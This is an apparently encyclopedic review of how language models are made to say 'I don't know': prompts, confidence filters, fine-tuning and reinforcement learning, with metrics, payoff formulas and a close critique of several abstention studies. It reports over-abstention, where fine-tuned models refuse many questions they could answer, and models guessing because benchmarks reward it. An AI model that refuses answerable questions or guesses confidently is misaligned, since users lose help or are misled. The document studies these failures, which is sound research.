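# Prompted and Trained Abstention in Language Models

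## Abstention and how it is measured

Abstention means declining to answer a question, most simply by replying "I don't know". A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment (a token) is likely to come next. When asked a factual question, it usually produces a fluent answer whether or not it learned enough in training to answer correctly. Researchers call the false answers hallucinations. Ideally, a model would decline every question it would get wrong and answer all the others. Real systems give some wrong answers and also decline some questions they would have answered correctly. The second error is called over-abstention.

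Prompted abstention uses an instruction or a few examples in the prompt to get a model to abstain. A confidence filter is a rule outside the model that withholds doubtful answers. Trained abstention comes from further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers compare these methods partly to find out which works best. The comparison also bears on self-knowledge, which is how well a model's outputs or internal states predict whether its answer is right.

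### Reasons to decline

*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), groups the reasons for abstaining by whether they arise from the model's knowledge, the question, or human values. A model might abstain on "In which city was the composer Niels Gade born?" because it does not know the answer, Copenhagen. More knowledge would not help a model answer "In which city was the composer born?" because the question does not name the composer. A model should decline to give the home address of one of Gade's living descendants, even if it could, to protect that person's privacy.

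When a question lacks information, "I don't know" (or a request for the missing name) is the right reply for every model, so test builders can label it in advance. The right reply to the question about Gade's birthplace depends on the model, which should answer if it would produce "Copenhagen" and abstain otherwise. Researchers therefore have to run the model before they can label the right reply, and those labels become outdated once further training changes the model. Wen and colleagues also observe that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable or in keeping with human values.

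The experiments compared below mostly use questions that have an answer the model may not know. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls abstaining on such questions epistemic abstention. Some experiments also include unanswerable questions. Refusals of unsafe requests are a separate subject with its own literature.

### Three routes to "I don't know"

Suppose that a model's best guess at Gade's birthplace is Leipzig, where he worked for some years as a conductor.

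A prompt can prevent the mistake by allowing the model to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the line "If you are uncertain or don't know the answer, answer 'I don't know'". With this line, the model may output "I don't know" instead of "Leipzig". The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the line restores the old behaviour. Other prompts include example questions answered with refusals, add "unknown" to a list of options, or give the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.

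A confidence filter acts after the model has answered. A separate procedure gives the answer a confidence score and compares it with a threshold. If the model answers "Leipzig" with a score of 0.35 and the threshold is 0.7, the user sees "I don't know". If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, the user sees "Leipzig". The literature also calls this selective answering or selective prediction.

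Training changes the weights so that the model generates the abstention itself. There are several ways to do it.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the target replies paired with a set of questions. To teach abstention, researchers typically run the model on training questions and set "I don't know" as the target for those it gets wrong. The model that answered "Leipzig" would then train on "I don't know" for that question.

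Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same question, with the better one labeled. For the model in the example, "I don't know" would be better than "Leipzig", but for a model that reliably produces "Copenhagen", the correct answer would be better than "I don't know". Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on these pairs. An older approach first trains a reward model on them, then trains the language model to score well under it.

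In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a grader scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Most reinforcement learning on question answering rewards only correctness. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that such rewards do not penalise guessing and often make a model's confidence less trustworthy. The TruthRL method instead gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

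The routes also differ in whether an answer remains after the system abstains. A filter withholds an answer the model has already produced, such as "Leipzig", and an operator can release it by lowering the threshold. A trained model that replies "I don't know" has produced no candidate answer to release.

### Coverage, risk and matched coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a filter ranks a model's answers to ten questions from most to least confident, and in that order they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. If the filter releases all ten, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. Releasing only the top eight lowers risk to 25%, the top five to 20%, and the top three to zero. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, and a lower curve means a better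 system. Researchers often summarize the curve as the average risk over all the cut-offs, called the area under the curve, which is 0.19 in this example.

A model with a fixed prompt, or one trained to abstain, usually has no such setting to adjust, so its results give a single point in the same plane.

Many studies of trained abstention report a single figure, and Zhang and colleagues use an example to show how that misleads. A cautious model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The cautious model has a much lower hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions), at 0.05% against 8%, but also much lower overall accuracy, at 4.95% against 72%. Neither figure shows which model abstains better, because the second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident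 about.

Any score over all questions has to assign a value to abstention. Overall accuracy counts it as an error. The hallucination rate counts it as a success, so a system would improve its hallucination rate even by withholding answers at random. Accuracy minus hallucination rate values abstention halfway between an error and a correct answer. Risk needs no such value because it ignores declined questions, but it therefore leaves out the correct answers lost by declining.

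Zong and colleagues report a case of that last failure. They tested Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions weighted towards obscure people and things, with and without an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The instruction cut risk from 68.3% to 12.1%, but it also cut coverage from 96.3% to 0.2%, so the model withheld almost everything it could have answered correctly along with its errors.

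The remedy is to compare methods at matched coverage, meaning that both answer the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues count how many answers the trained model gives, release exactly that many of the filtered model's most confident answers, and compare the error rates. If a trained model answers five of the ten questions above, it beats the filter with no wrong answers, ties with one, and loses with two. The comparison holds only at the trained model's own coverage. A model can have lower risk there because it chooses better which questions to decline or because it gives better answers, and Zhang and colleagues split risk into those two parts.

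To judge whether a model abstains on the right questions, an experimenter needs to know what it would have answered. Whenever the model abstains, Zong and colleagues ask for its best guess in a follow-up and grade it. They then add the share of would-be errors that the abstentions caught to the share of correct answers that the model kept, and subtract one. The result measures discrimination, or how well the model's abstentions target its would-be errors. It is 1 when the model abstains on every question it would have answered wrongly and no others, and 0 when its abstentions are unrelated to correctness. In the ten-question example, a filter that releases the top five catches three of the four errors and keeps four of the six correct answers, which gives 0.75 + 0.67 − 1, or about 0.42. The two correct answers it withholds are its over-abstention. Llama-3-8B under the plain instruction scored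 0.006.

Over-abstention is sometimes defined more broadly. Wen and colleagues list an over-conservativeness score that counts every refusal of an answerable question, including refusals where the model's answer would have been wrong. A model that refuses only the answerable questions it would get wrong is therefore still scored as over-cautious. They recommend reporting several measures together, because no single one covers the quality of both answers and refusals.

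All of these numbers depend on judging whether an answer is right. Matching the answer against a list of accepted strings takes little compute but rejects valid answers that the list omits. Most recent studies use another language model as the grader. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, checked both methods against human-reviewed labels on 240 replies. The model grader agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies and string matching on 83.8%, and switching between them changed the outcome of two of the study's planned hypothesis tests. Zhang and colleagues found 91% agreement between their model grader and human annotators on 300 outputs, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements the grader had failed to credit a correct answer. Graders also need a rule for hedged replies. Zhang and colleagues instructed theirs to count a wrong answer as wrong even when it comes with "I think".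 Grading error alone is reason to be cautious about gaps of a point or two between abstention methods.

### When answering pays

How cautious a system ought to be depends on what an error costs. Let a correct answer earn R, let a wrong one lose b, and let an abstention earn g. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × R − (1 − p) × b

and abstaining earns g. Answering is better when

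p × R − (1 − p) × b > g.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives p × (R + b) > g + b, and so

p > (g + b) / (R + b).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. Answering is better than abstaining when the probability of being right is above it. Moon traces this kind of rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a classifier should reject a case.

With +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Zong and colleagues raise the payoff for abstaining to +0.4 in their main experiments, which raises the threshold to (0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.7. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer under the first set of payoffs and abstain under the second.

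Ordinary right-or-wrong grading sets R = 1 and both b and g to zero, which makes the threshold zero. A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this in general form and argue that it helps explain why models guess, since nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined graded this way and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a threshold and the matching penalty for wrong answers in the question.

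Other papers use other payoffs. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) varies the reward and the penalty on multiple-choice questions and gives abstaining a score of zero. With +1 for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one, an answer with a 95% chance of being right is still worth giving, because its expected score is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55. With +3 and −1, the threshold for answering is 0.25, exactly the chance of a blind guess being right among four options. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) use payoffs that can set the threshold, t in the table below, to any chosen value. Applying the formula to each scheme shows which ones reward the same behaviour.

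| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ordinary right-or-wrong grading |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | TruthRL |
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Zong and colleagues |
| 1 | −8 | 0 | 0.89 | Wu, Tam and colleagues |
| 8 | −1 | 0 | 0.11 | Wu, Tam and colleagues |
| 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 | t | Kalai and colleagues |
| 1 | 0 | t | t | Moon |
| 1 | −1 | 2t − 1 | t | Wu, Liu and colleagues |
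| 1 − t | −t | 0 | t | Terven and colleagues |

In the scheme that Terven and colleagues use, the average score per question equals coverage multiplied by the difference between accuracy on the answers given and the threshold t. In the single-score example, one model answers 80% of questions at 90% accuracy and the other answers 5% at 99%. At t = 0.75, the first scores 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 and the second scores 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012. At t = 0.95, the first falls to −0.04, which is worse than never answering, while the second scores 0.002. Which model is preferable depends on how serious a mistake is.

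### Four confidence scores

The formula depends on p, which nobody observes, so a filter must use a score in its place. Four kinds of score are common.

The simplest confidence score is based on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its own answer. If it produced "Leipzig" as two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the score can be their geometric mean, about 0.73. Zhang and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order, and leave out any reasoning written before the answer. The score takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It measures how likely the model was to produce those exact words, so an answer with several acceptable phrasings can get a low score even though the model nearly always produces one of them.

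P(True), which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, shows the model its answer in a new prompt and asks whether the answer is true. The score is the probability of the token "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". This score lies between 0 and 1, but it needs correcting before it can be used as an estimate of p. Terven and colleagues take the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens, multiply it by one constant, add another, and convert the result to a probability. They fit the constants on 500 answers they had already checked for correctness. A difference of 2 corresponds to a raw P(True) of 0.88. If the fitted constants were 0.5 and −1, the corrected probability would be 0.5.

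Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. Zhang and colleagues sample ten further answers to each question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy as the sum of −q × ln q over the groups, where q is each group's share of the samples. Ten samples that all name Leipzig give an entropy of 0. Five for Leipzig, three for Copenhagen and two for Aarhus give about 1.03, and a filter would treat the answer as doubtful. The method needs many generations per question, and it fails to flag a wrong answer that the model gives every time, as when it always names Leipzig in the Gade example.

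A probe takes as input the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while producing each token. Zhang and colleagues fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that uses the hidden state at the last token of the reply to predict whether the answer was right. Once fitted, the probe adds almost no computation. Fitting it requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and they refit it whenever training has changed the model.

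Some experiments instead prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This method works even when the developer gives access only to the model's text output.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with the standard example from weather forecasting, in which it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

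Suppose a model gives ten answers, six right and four wrong. A score of 0.6 for every answer is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are right, but it is useless for choosing between them. A score of 0.99 for each right answer and 0.95 for each wrong one is badly calibrated, since the answers rated at 0.95 are never right, but it separates right from wrong perfectly.

With payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4, the threshold is 0.7. A filter using A withholds everything and earns 10 × 0.4 = 4 points. A filter using B releases everything and earns 6 − 4 = 2 points, so the calibrated score does better. But B can be repaired by raising the cut-off. Any cut-off between 0.95 and 0.99 releases the six right answers and withholds the four wrong ones, which earns 7.6 points, and a sample of checked answers is enough to find such a cut-off. A cannot be repaired in a comparable way, because recalibration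 stretches or shifts scores without changing their order and so cannot create the ranking that A lacks.

Comparisons at matched coverage test only discrimination, because they depend on the order of the scores and not on their size. Setting a threshold from a table of payoffs also requires calibration.

Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5 for A and 1 for B. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The result, called the expected calibration error, is 0 for A and 0.37 for B with ten equal bins.

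The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Terven and colleagues warn that it mixes the two properties. It is 0.24 for A and 0.36 for B, which makes A look better even though A does not separate right answers from wrong ones and B always does.

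## An "I don't know" prompt against fine-tuning on a model's own mistakes

Two research groups made the early side-by-side comparisons of prompted and trained abstention, both on Meta's 2023 Llama 2 chat models. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) mainly used the smallest, Llama-2-7b-chat. Yang and colleagues ran a parallel project in 2023 on what they called honesty. Both groups concluded that telling a model to say "I don't know" helps, but that fine-tuning it on its own mistakes helps more. The models are now several generations old, but the training recipe and the scores are still in use, and Cheng and colleagues published enough figures to test the conclusion.

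### Building the dataset

The dataset pairs questions with the replies a particular model should give, so the first step is to find out what that model can answer. Cheng and colleagues took 87,622 questions for training and validation from TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, and sampled ten answers to each from Llama-2-7b-chat. A program marked an answer correct if it contained one of the accepted answers, a check that agrees with human graders about 90% of the time on TriviaQA.

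The paper measures the model's confidence on each question by the share of its ten answers that are right. It labels a question known if this share reaches a cut-off, called the Ik ("I know") threshold, and unknown otherwise. The main experiments set the cut-off at 1.0, so a question counts as known only if all ten answers are right.

For a question labeled known, the target reply is one of the model's own correct answers. For one labeled unknown, it is a fixed refusal that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge" and adds that the speaker is not sure of the answer. If Llama 2 names Copenhagen as Niels Gade's birthplace in nine samples and Leipzig in the tenth, the question is labeled unknown, and the model trains on the refusal even though it nearly always gets the answer right.

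The prompting alternative to fine-tuning places one line before each question. The line asks the model to answer and adds "if you don't know the answer, only reply with 'I don't know'". This method needs no sampling, labels or training.

Cheng and colleagues trained on the dataset in five ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the target replies.
- Direct preference optimization starts from a model fine-tuned on half of the data. That model answers the other half, and its replies supply the preference pairs. On a known question a correct answer beats the refusal, and on an unknown question the refusal beats a wrong answer.
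- Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, uses a reward model trained on pairs of the same kind.
- Best-of-ten sampling uses that reward model at the time of answering. The fine-tuned model writes ten replies and the system returns the one with the highest reward.
- Hindsight instruction relabelling writes a confidence level into the instruction. The researchers built ten versions of the dataset, with cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0, and put before each question a line giving the "current knowledge expression confidence level", equal to 1.1 minus the cut-off. They added an eleventh version, with level 0, in which every reply is a refusal, and fine-tuned one model on all of them together.

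The last method combines prompting and training. After training, the user can change how cautious the model is by changing a number in the prompt. A lower number makes the model more cautious. Level 0.1 corresponds to the strictest real cut-off, ten right answers out of ten, and level 1.0 to the loosest, one out of ten, so the number is not the probability of being right that the model must reach.

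### The four quadrants

Cheng and colleagues sort each test question into one of four "knowledge quadrants". A right answer is a "known known", and a wrong answer is an "unknown unknown". A refusal is a "known unknown" if the model doesn't know the answer, and an "unknown known", or over-abstention, if it does. Their main score, the truthful rate, is the share of questions that are known knowns or known unknowns.

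The test set has 11,313 TriviaQA questions, of which 45.05% are known to Llama-2-7b-chat and 54.95% unknown. Results in the table are percentages of all questions. The last column is for Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries not used in training. The bottom row is calculated from the label shares and is the score a system would get by refusing every question.

| Method | Right answers | Unknown questions declined | Truthful rate | Truthful rate on Natural Questions |
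|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 61.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 69.92 |
| Hindsight instruction relabelling | 27.36 | 48.55 | 75.91 | 72.30 |
| Proximal policy optimization | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 65.21 |
| Direct preference optimization | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 66.51 |
| Best-of-ten sampling | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 67.95 |
| Refusing everything | 0 | 54.95 | 54.95 | 75.35 |

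On TriviaQA every trained model beats the prompt, and the best total is 78.96%. Supervised fine-tuning does so by declining many more questions. It declines 84% of the unknown questions, against 54% for the prompt, but it also declines 43% of the known questions, which the model had answered correctly ten times out of ten. The known questions it declines make up 19.24% of all questions. The fine-tuned model's share of right answers is almost nine points lower than the prompt's.

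Preference training recovers most of that loss. Direct preference optimization gives more right answers than the prompt and also declines more of the unknown questions, so extra caution cannot explain its lead. The same is true of best-of-ten sampling, although it generates ten replies to every question and uses a second model to choose among them. These two rows are the paper's best evidence that training had an effect the prompt did not.

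### What the truthful rate rewards

The truthful rate treats the two kinds of mistake unequally. A question that a model got right in nine samples out of ten counts as unknown, so a refusal gets full credit, while an answer gets credit only if it is right. Refusing an unknown question therefore never scores worse than answering it, however likely the model was to answer correctly.

The confidence threshold that this implies can be worked out roughly. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, and treat each sample as independent. The question is known with probability p¹⁰, so a refusal earns 1 − p¹⁰ on average, and an answer earns p. Refusing pays when

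1 − p¹⁰ > p,

which holds for p below about 0.84. A model that is 75% likely to be right does better by refusing. The prompt tells the model to refuse if it doesn't know the answer, and nothing in those words suggests that being right three times in four counts as not knowing. The fine-tuned models had 78,899 training examples from which to pick up the convention.

The rule matters more on harder questions. Llama-2-7b-chat knew only 24.65% of Natural Questions by the ten-out-of-ten standard, so refusing everything would score 75.35%, higher than any of the trained models. The ranking of the methods also changes. Hindsight instruction relabelling, the most cautious method on TriviaQA, ranks first, and best-of-ten sampling falls behind supervised fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues attribute the change to preference training, which encourages the model to answer more questions. That is plausible,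 but it means the order of the methods on this set mostly reflects how often each one refuses.

Yang and colleagues introduced scores that avoid this problem. They compare a model after training with the same model before it. The prudence score is the share of the questions the starting model could not answer correctly that the trained model declines. The over-conservativeness score is the share of the questions the starting model answered correctly that the trained model declines. The honesty score averages prudence with one minus over-conservativeness:

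honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that refuses everything has prudence and over-conservativeness of 100%, and one that never refuses has 0% on both, so both get an honesty score of 50%. The honesty score is Zong and colleagues' discrimination measure plus one, divided by two, except that Yang and colleagues use the starting model to decide which answers would have been right. Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored markedly higher on honesty, with no reported loss of performance on other tasks.

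Applied to the TriviaQA labels, the formula gives the supervised fine-tuned model a prudence of 84%, an over-conservativeness of 43% and an honesty score of about 71%. Cheng and colleagues do not tabulate how many known questions the prompted model declined, but its honesty score can still be given an upper limit. Its right answers made up 37.36% of the test set, and known questions 45.05%. If it was right on every known question that it answered, it must have wrongly declined at least 7.7% of the test set, or 17% of the known questions. With a prudence of 54%, its honesty score is then at most about 68%. Fine-tuning still scores higher, but this calculation only establishes a lead of at least two or three points, compared with nearly eight on the truthful rate.

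### The cut-off, the size of the model and borrowed labels

Raising the cut-off for a known question puts more refusals into the training data. The fine-tuned model then gives fewer right answers, declines more unknown questions and gets a higher truthful rate. Cheng and colleagues read this as a sign that a strict cut-off helps the model separate what it knows from what it doesn't. But relabelling could explain at least part of the rise in the truthful rate. If the test questions get new labels along with the training questions, a higher cut-off turns some known questions into unknown ones, and refusals that used to count as mistakes count as correct. The truthful rate would then rise even if the model's behaviour didn't change.

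Cheng and colleagues also repeated supervised fine-tuning on the larger Llama 2 chat models, each with a dataset built from its own answers. In two further runs, they trained the 7b model on datasets built from the answers of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. The table adds coverage and risk, calculated from the published quadrants. All figures are percentages.

| Model and source of labels | Right answers | Unknown declined | Known declined | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk |
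|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b, own labels | 28.6 | 46.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 | 34.6 | 17.4 |
| 13b, own labels | 33.9 | 41.4 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 41.1 | 17.5 |
| 70b, own labels | 57.8 | 22.7 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 66.4 | 13.0 |
| 7b, Mistral's labels | 18.4 | 50.7 | 27.7 | 3.3 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
| 7b, Baichuan's labels | 8.9 | 53.1 | 36.4 | 1.7 | 10.6 | 16.2 |

The truthful rate rises from 74.75% for the 7b model to 75.35% for the 13b and 80.55% for the 70b. Cheng and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at telling what they know. The 70b model answers almost twice as many questions as the 7b, with fewer errors among them. But it also knows more, which raises the truthful rate even if the model is no better at telling what it knows, so we can't tell from these rates whether self-knowledge improved. The researchers also chose the final version of the 70b model differently from the others. The version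 with the lowest validation loss wrongly refused many questions it could answer, so they used the one from the last round of training.

The runs that train Llama on other models' labels are more informative about self-knowledge. Mistral's and Baichuan's datasets contain more refusals than Llama's own, and the models trained on them refuse more. Their remaining answers are hardly more reliable, which suggests that the additional refusals did not fall mainly on the least certain answers. With Baichuan's labels, the model answers about one question in ten and gets 16% of those wrong, close to the 17% it gets wrong when it answers a third of the questions. Its truthful rate, 61.9%, is below the prompt's. Much the same questions are hard for every model, so a model that had only learned to spot obscure-looking questions should have done almost as well with another model's labels. The gain from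 Llama's own labels therefore suggests that training connects refusal to something about the model's own knowledge. The comparison is confounded, because the share of refusals changed along with the source of the labels.

Hindsight instruction relabelling trains a single model with the confidence level in its instruction. At each cut-off, this model had a higher truthful rate than a model fine-tuned for that cut-off alone, with similar numbers in each quadrant, so one round of training could replace ten. Later projects train models to follow a stated confidence threshold, which is easier to interpret than a "knowledge expression confidence level".

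### How fair the test was to the prompt

Cheng and colleagues base their claim that prompts are not enough on a single prompt. They report no other wording, no example questions and no prompt that describes how strict to be. They explored training much more thoroughly, comparing five methods, trying five weights for one term in the preference objective and selecting most of the models on a validation set. The paper does not show whether a prompt developed on the same validation set would have done better.

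The study also did not match coverage. The prompted model answered 37.36% of the test questions correctly, while the supervised fine-tuned model answered only 34.57% in total, right or wrong. The prompted model therefore answered more questions, which accounts for an unknown number of its errors. Matching coverage would require ranking the prompted model's answers by confidence, and the study includes no confidence filter. This omission is odd, because agreement among the ten sampled answers used to build the dataset already provides a confidence score. An obvious third method to compare would have been to sample ten answers at test time and withhold an answer when they disagree.

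The evaluation also depends on how refusals are worded, because a program identifies them by looking for the refusal template in the reply. Direct preference optimization on its own sometimes failed to reproduce the template correctly, and its truthful rate was 66.14%, slightly below the prompt's. Adding a small supervised term to keep the wording intact raised the rate to 77.89%. That gain of almost twelve points is larger than the method's lead over the prompt, though the supervised term may have improved more than the wording. Even so, a refusal phrased in an unexpected way would count as a wrong answer, and a model trained on tens of thousands of identical refusals is less likely to vary the wording than one following a single line of instructions.

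Labels drawn from the same model seem to favour training, and part of that advantage is fair. The borrowed-label runs suggest that the labels carry real information about what this particular model can answer, and it is fair for fine-tuning to use it. But the labels also carry the ten-out-of-ten rule, which the scoring applies and the prompt never mentions. A prompt that told the model to answer only if it would be right every time would have been a closer competitor to fine-tuning. The study therefore shows that training beat this instruction under this rule, but not how much of the gap comes from the rule.

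The prompt did well on ALCUNA, a set of questions about artificial entities made by altering the attributes of real ones, so no model can have learned the answers. The prompted Llama 2 refused 91.67% of the 8,857 questions, and most of the trained models refused about 98%. With the same prompt, it refused only 54% of the unknown TriviaQA questions and 55% of the unknown Natural Questions. The prompt was nearly enough when the subject of the question did not exist, but much weaker when the model knew something about the subject and could produce a plausible answer. However, ALCUNA contains no questions the model should answer, so it cannot detect over-abstention.

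In the preprint's abstract, Cheng and colleagues say that the trained assistant can refuse most of its unknown questions. The prompted assistant could too, by the same labels. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, they make the milder claim that the trained assistant is more capable of declining questions outside its knowledge.

### Later work

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, object to sorting every question into known or unknown. They argue that a model that sometimes answers a question correctly has knowledge worth keeping, and that training it to refuse such questions makes it answer only when it is very certain. They use two cut-offs instead of one. Below the lower one, the model still learns to refuse. Between the two, it trains on the correct answer, with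 its own wrong answers as examples to avoid. In the Gade example, with nine right answers out of ten, the model would learn to say "Copenhagen". They report that their method had the highest truthful rate of those they compared.

More recent evidence suggests that the caution seen in supervised fine-tuning was not limited to Llama 2. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that answer using retrieved documents, including two, of 3 and 7 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned with the Trust-Align method to abstain. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3% in the smaller model and from 57.0% to 89.7% in the larger. But the fine-tuned models attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every other configuration attempted at least 78.7%. Accuracy on the questions they did attempt changed little, from 50.3% to 52.2% in the smaller model and from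 60.5% to 57.4% in the larger. If they had declined the answerable questions they were likely to get wrong, accuracy on the rest should have risen. *DeclineCraft* concludes that this kind of training moves a model "along the trade-off rather than beyond it".

*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) still uses this labelling scheme, defining known and unknown questions by what the model got right and wrong before training. Zhang and colleagues point out that sampling the answers in advance takes a lot of compute and that the labels describe only the version of the model that produced them. These drawbacks apply equally to R-Tuning, another early method of this family. Newer reinforcement learning methods such as TruthRL avoid them by grading the model's replies during training.

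## Stating the cost of a wrong answer in the prompt

Cheng and colleagues scored Llama 2's refusals by a strict rule that they did not state in the prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues propose writing such a rule into the question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge. Model A says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Under right-or-wrong grading, B outscores A because a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know". A developer who trains for high benchmark scores will therefore end up with something like B. Connecting the model to a search engine does not remove the problem, since guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

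WildBench, the only one of the ten benchmarks that gave partial credit, may be little better. Its graders rate replies from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" could score lower than a "fair" reply that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues expect little from adding hallucination tests, because a model that abstains well would do better on those but worse on nearly all other benchmarks.

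"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a line to each question that begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and then states the scoring: 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5 and 9 for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 the formula gives 3, but the paper prints 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalized wrong answers and stated the penalty in their instructions.

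Earlier hallucination tests also penalised mistakes, but mostly without telling the model. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains a lot does better if the penalty is heavy and worse if it is light, so no imperfect model scores best under every penalty. If the question states the penalty, one model can answer more readily at a confidence threshold of t = 0.5 than at t = 0.9, and score best at both. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, meaning that at every t the model answers the questions it has a greater than t chance of getting right and abstains on the rest. A tester can check for it by varying t and measuring accuracy and errors, without asking the model for a probability.

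They care more about stating the threshold t in the prompt than about its value. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but that harm varies with the question and the user, so they would accept arbitrary or even random thresholds. They also want the line added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, because developers already compete on those. They leave open whether existing models would follow it.

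### The I-CALM prompt

Zong and colleagues tested such a prompt, called I-CALM. It gives the payoffs, which in the main version are +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". It also asks the model to state its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. A separate system prompt lists five norms: tell the truth, treat all topics with respect and humility, make no assumptions without evidence, be responsible for your words, and honour reason and clarity.

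A model that abstains must still give its best guess. If it is unsure of Gade's birthplace, it writes "I don't know" and then, in the same reply, "Leipzig" with a confidence of perhaps 0.3. The researchers treat "I don't know" as the reply a user would see. They grade the guess to compute discrimination, which is the share of errors withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld.

The main subject was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which they ran at its minimal reasoning effort. (An appendix lists it under the identifier of a different model, GPT-5.5, probably by mistake.) Asked directly, it answered 96.5% of the 14,267 questions in PopQA and got 52.3% of those answers wrong. The researchers then added the parts of the prompt in stages:

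| Prompt | Coverage | Risk | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, +1 and −1 | 84.8% | 48.6% | 24.8% | 3.6% | 0.212 |
| The same, with +0.4 for abstaining | 68.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 10.0% | 0.381 |
| The same, with the norms | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% | 0.444 |

The error rate over all questions, counting best guesses as answers, stayed near 55% in the last two rows, so the norms did not make the model more knowledgeable. They changed which answers it withheld, and the share of its correct answers that it withheld nearly doubled.

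Four other models also took the full prompt. In the next table, the coverage of the last three follows from the other columns.

| Model | Risk when asked directly | Coverage | Risk | Errors withheld | Correct answers withheld | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 52.3% | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 19.2% | 0.444 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.3% | 53.1% | 41.9% | 64.8% | 16.7% | 0.481 |
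| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | about 71% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 12.1% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | about 45% | 51.5% | 68.5% | 19.5% | 0.490 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | about 50% | 70.5% | 55.9% | 27.4% | 0.285 |

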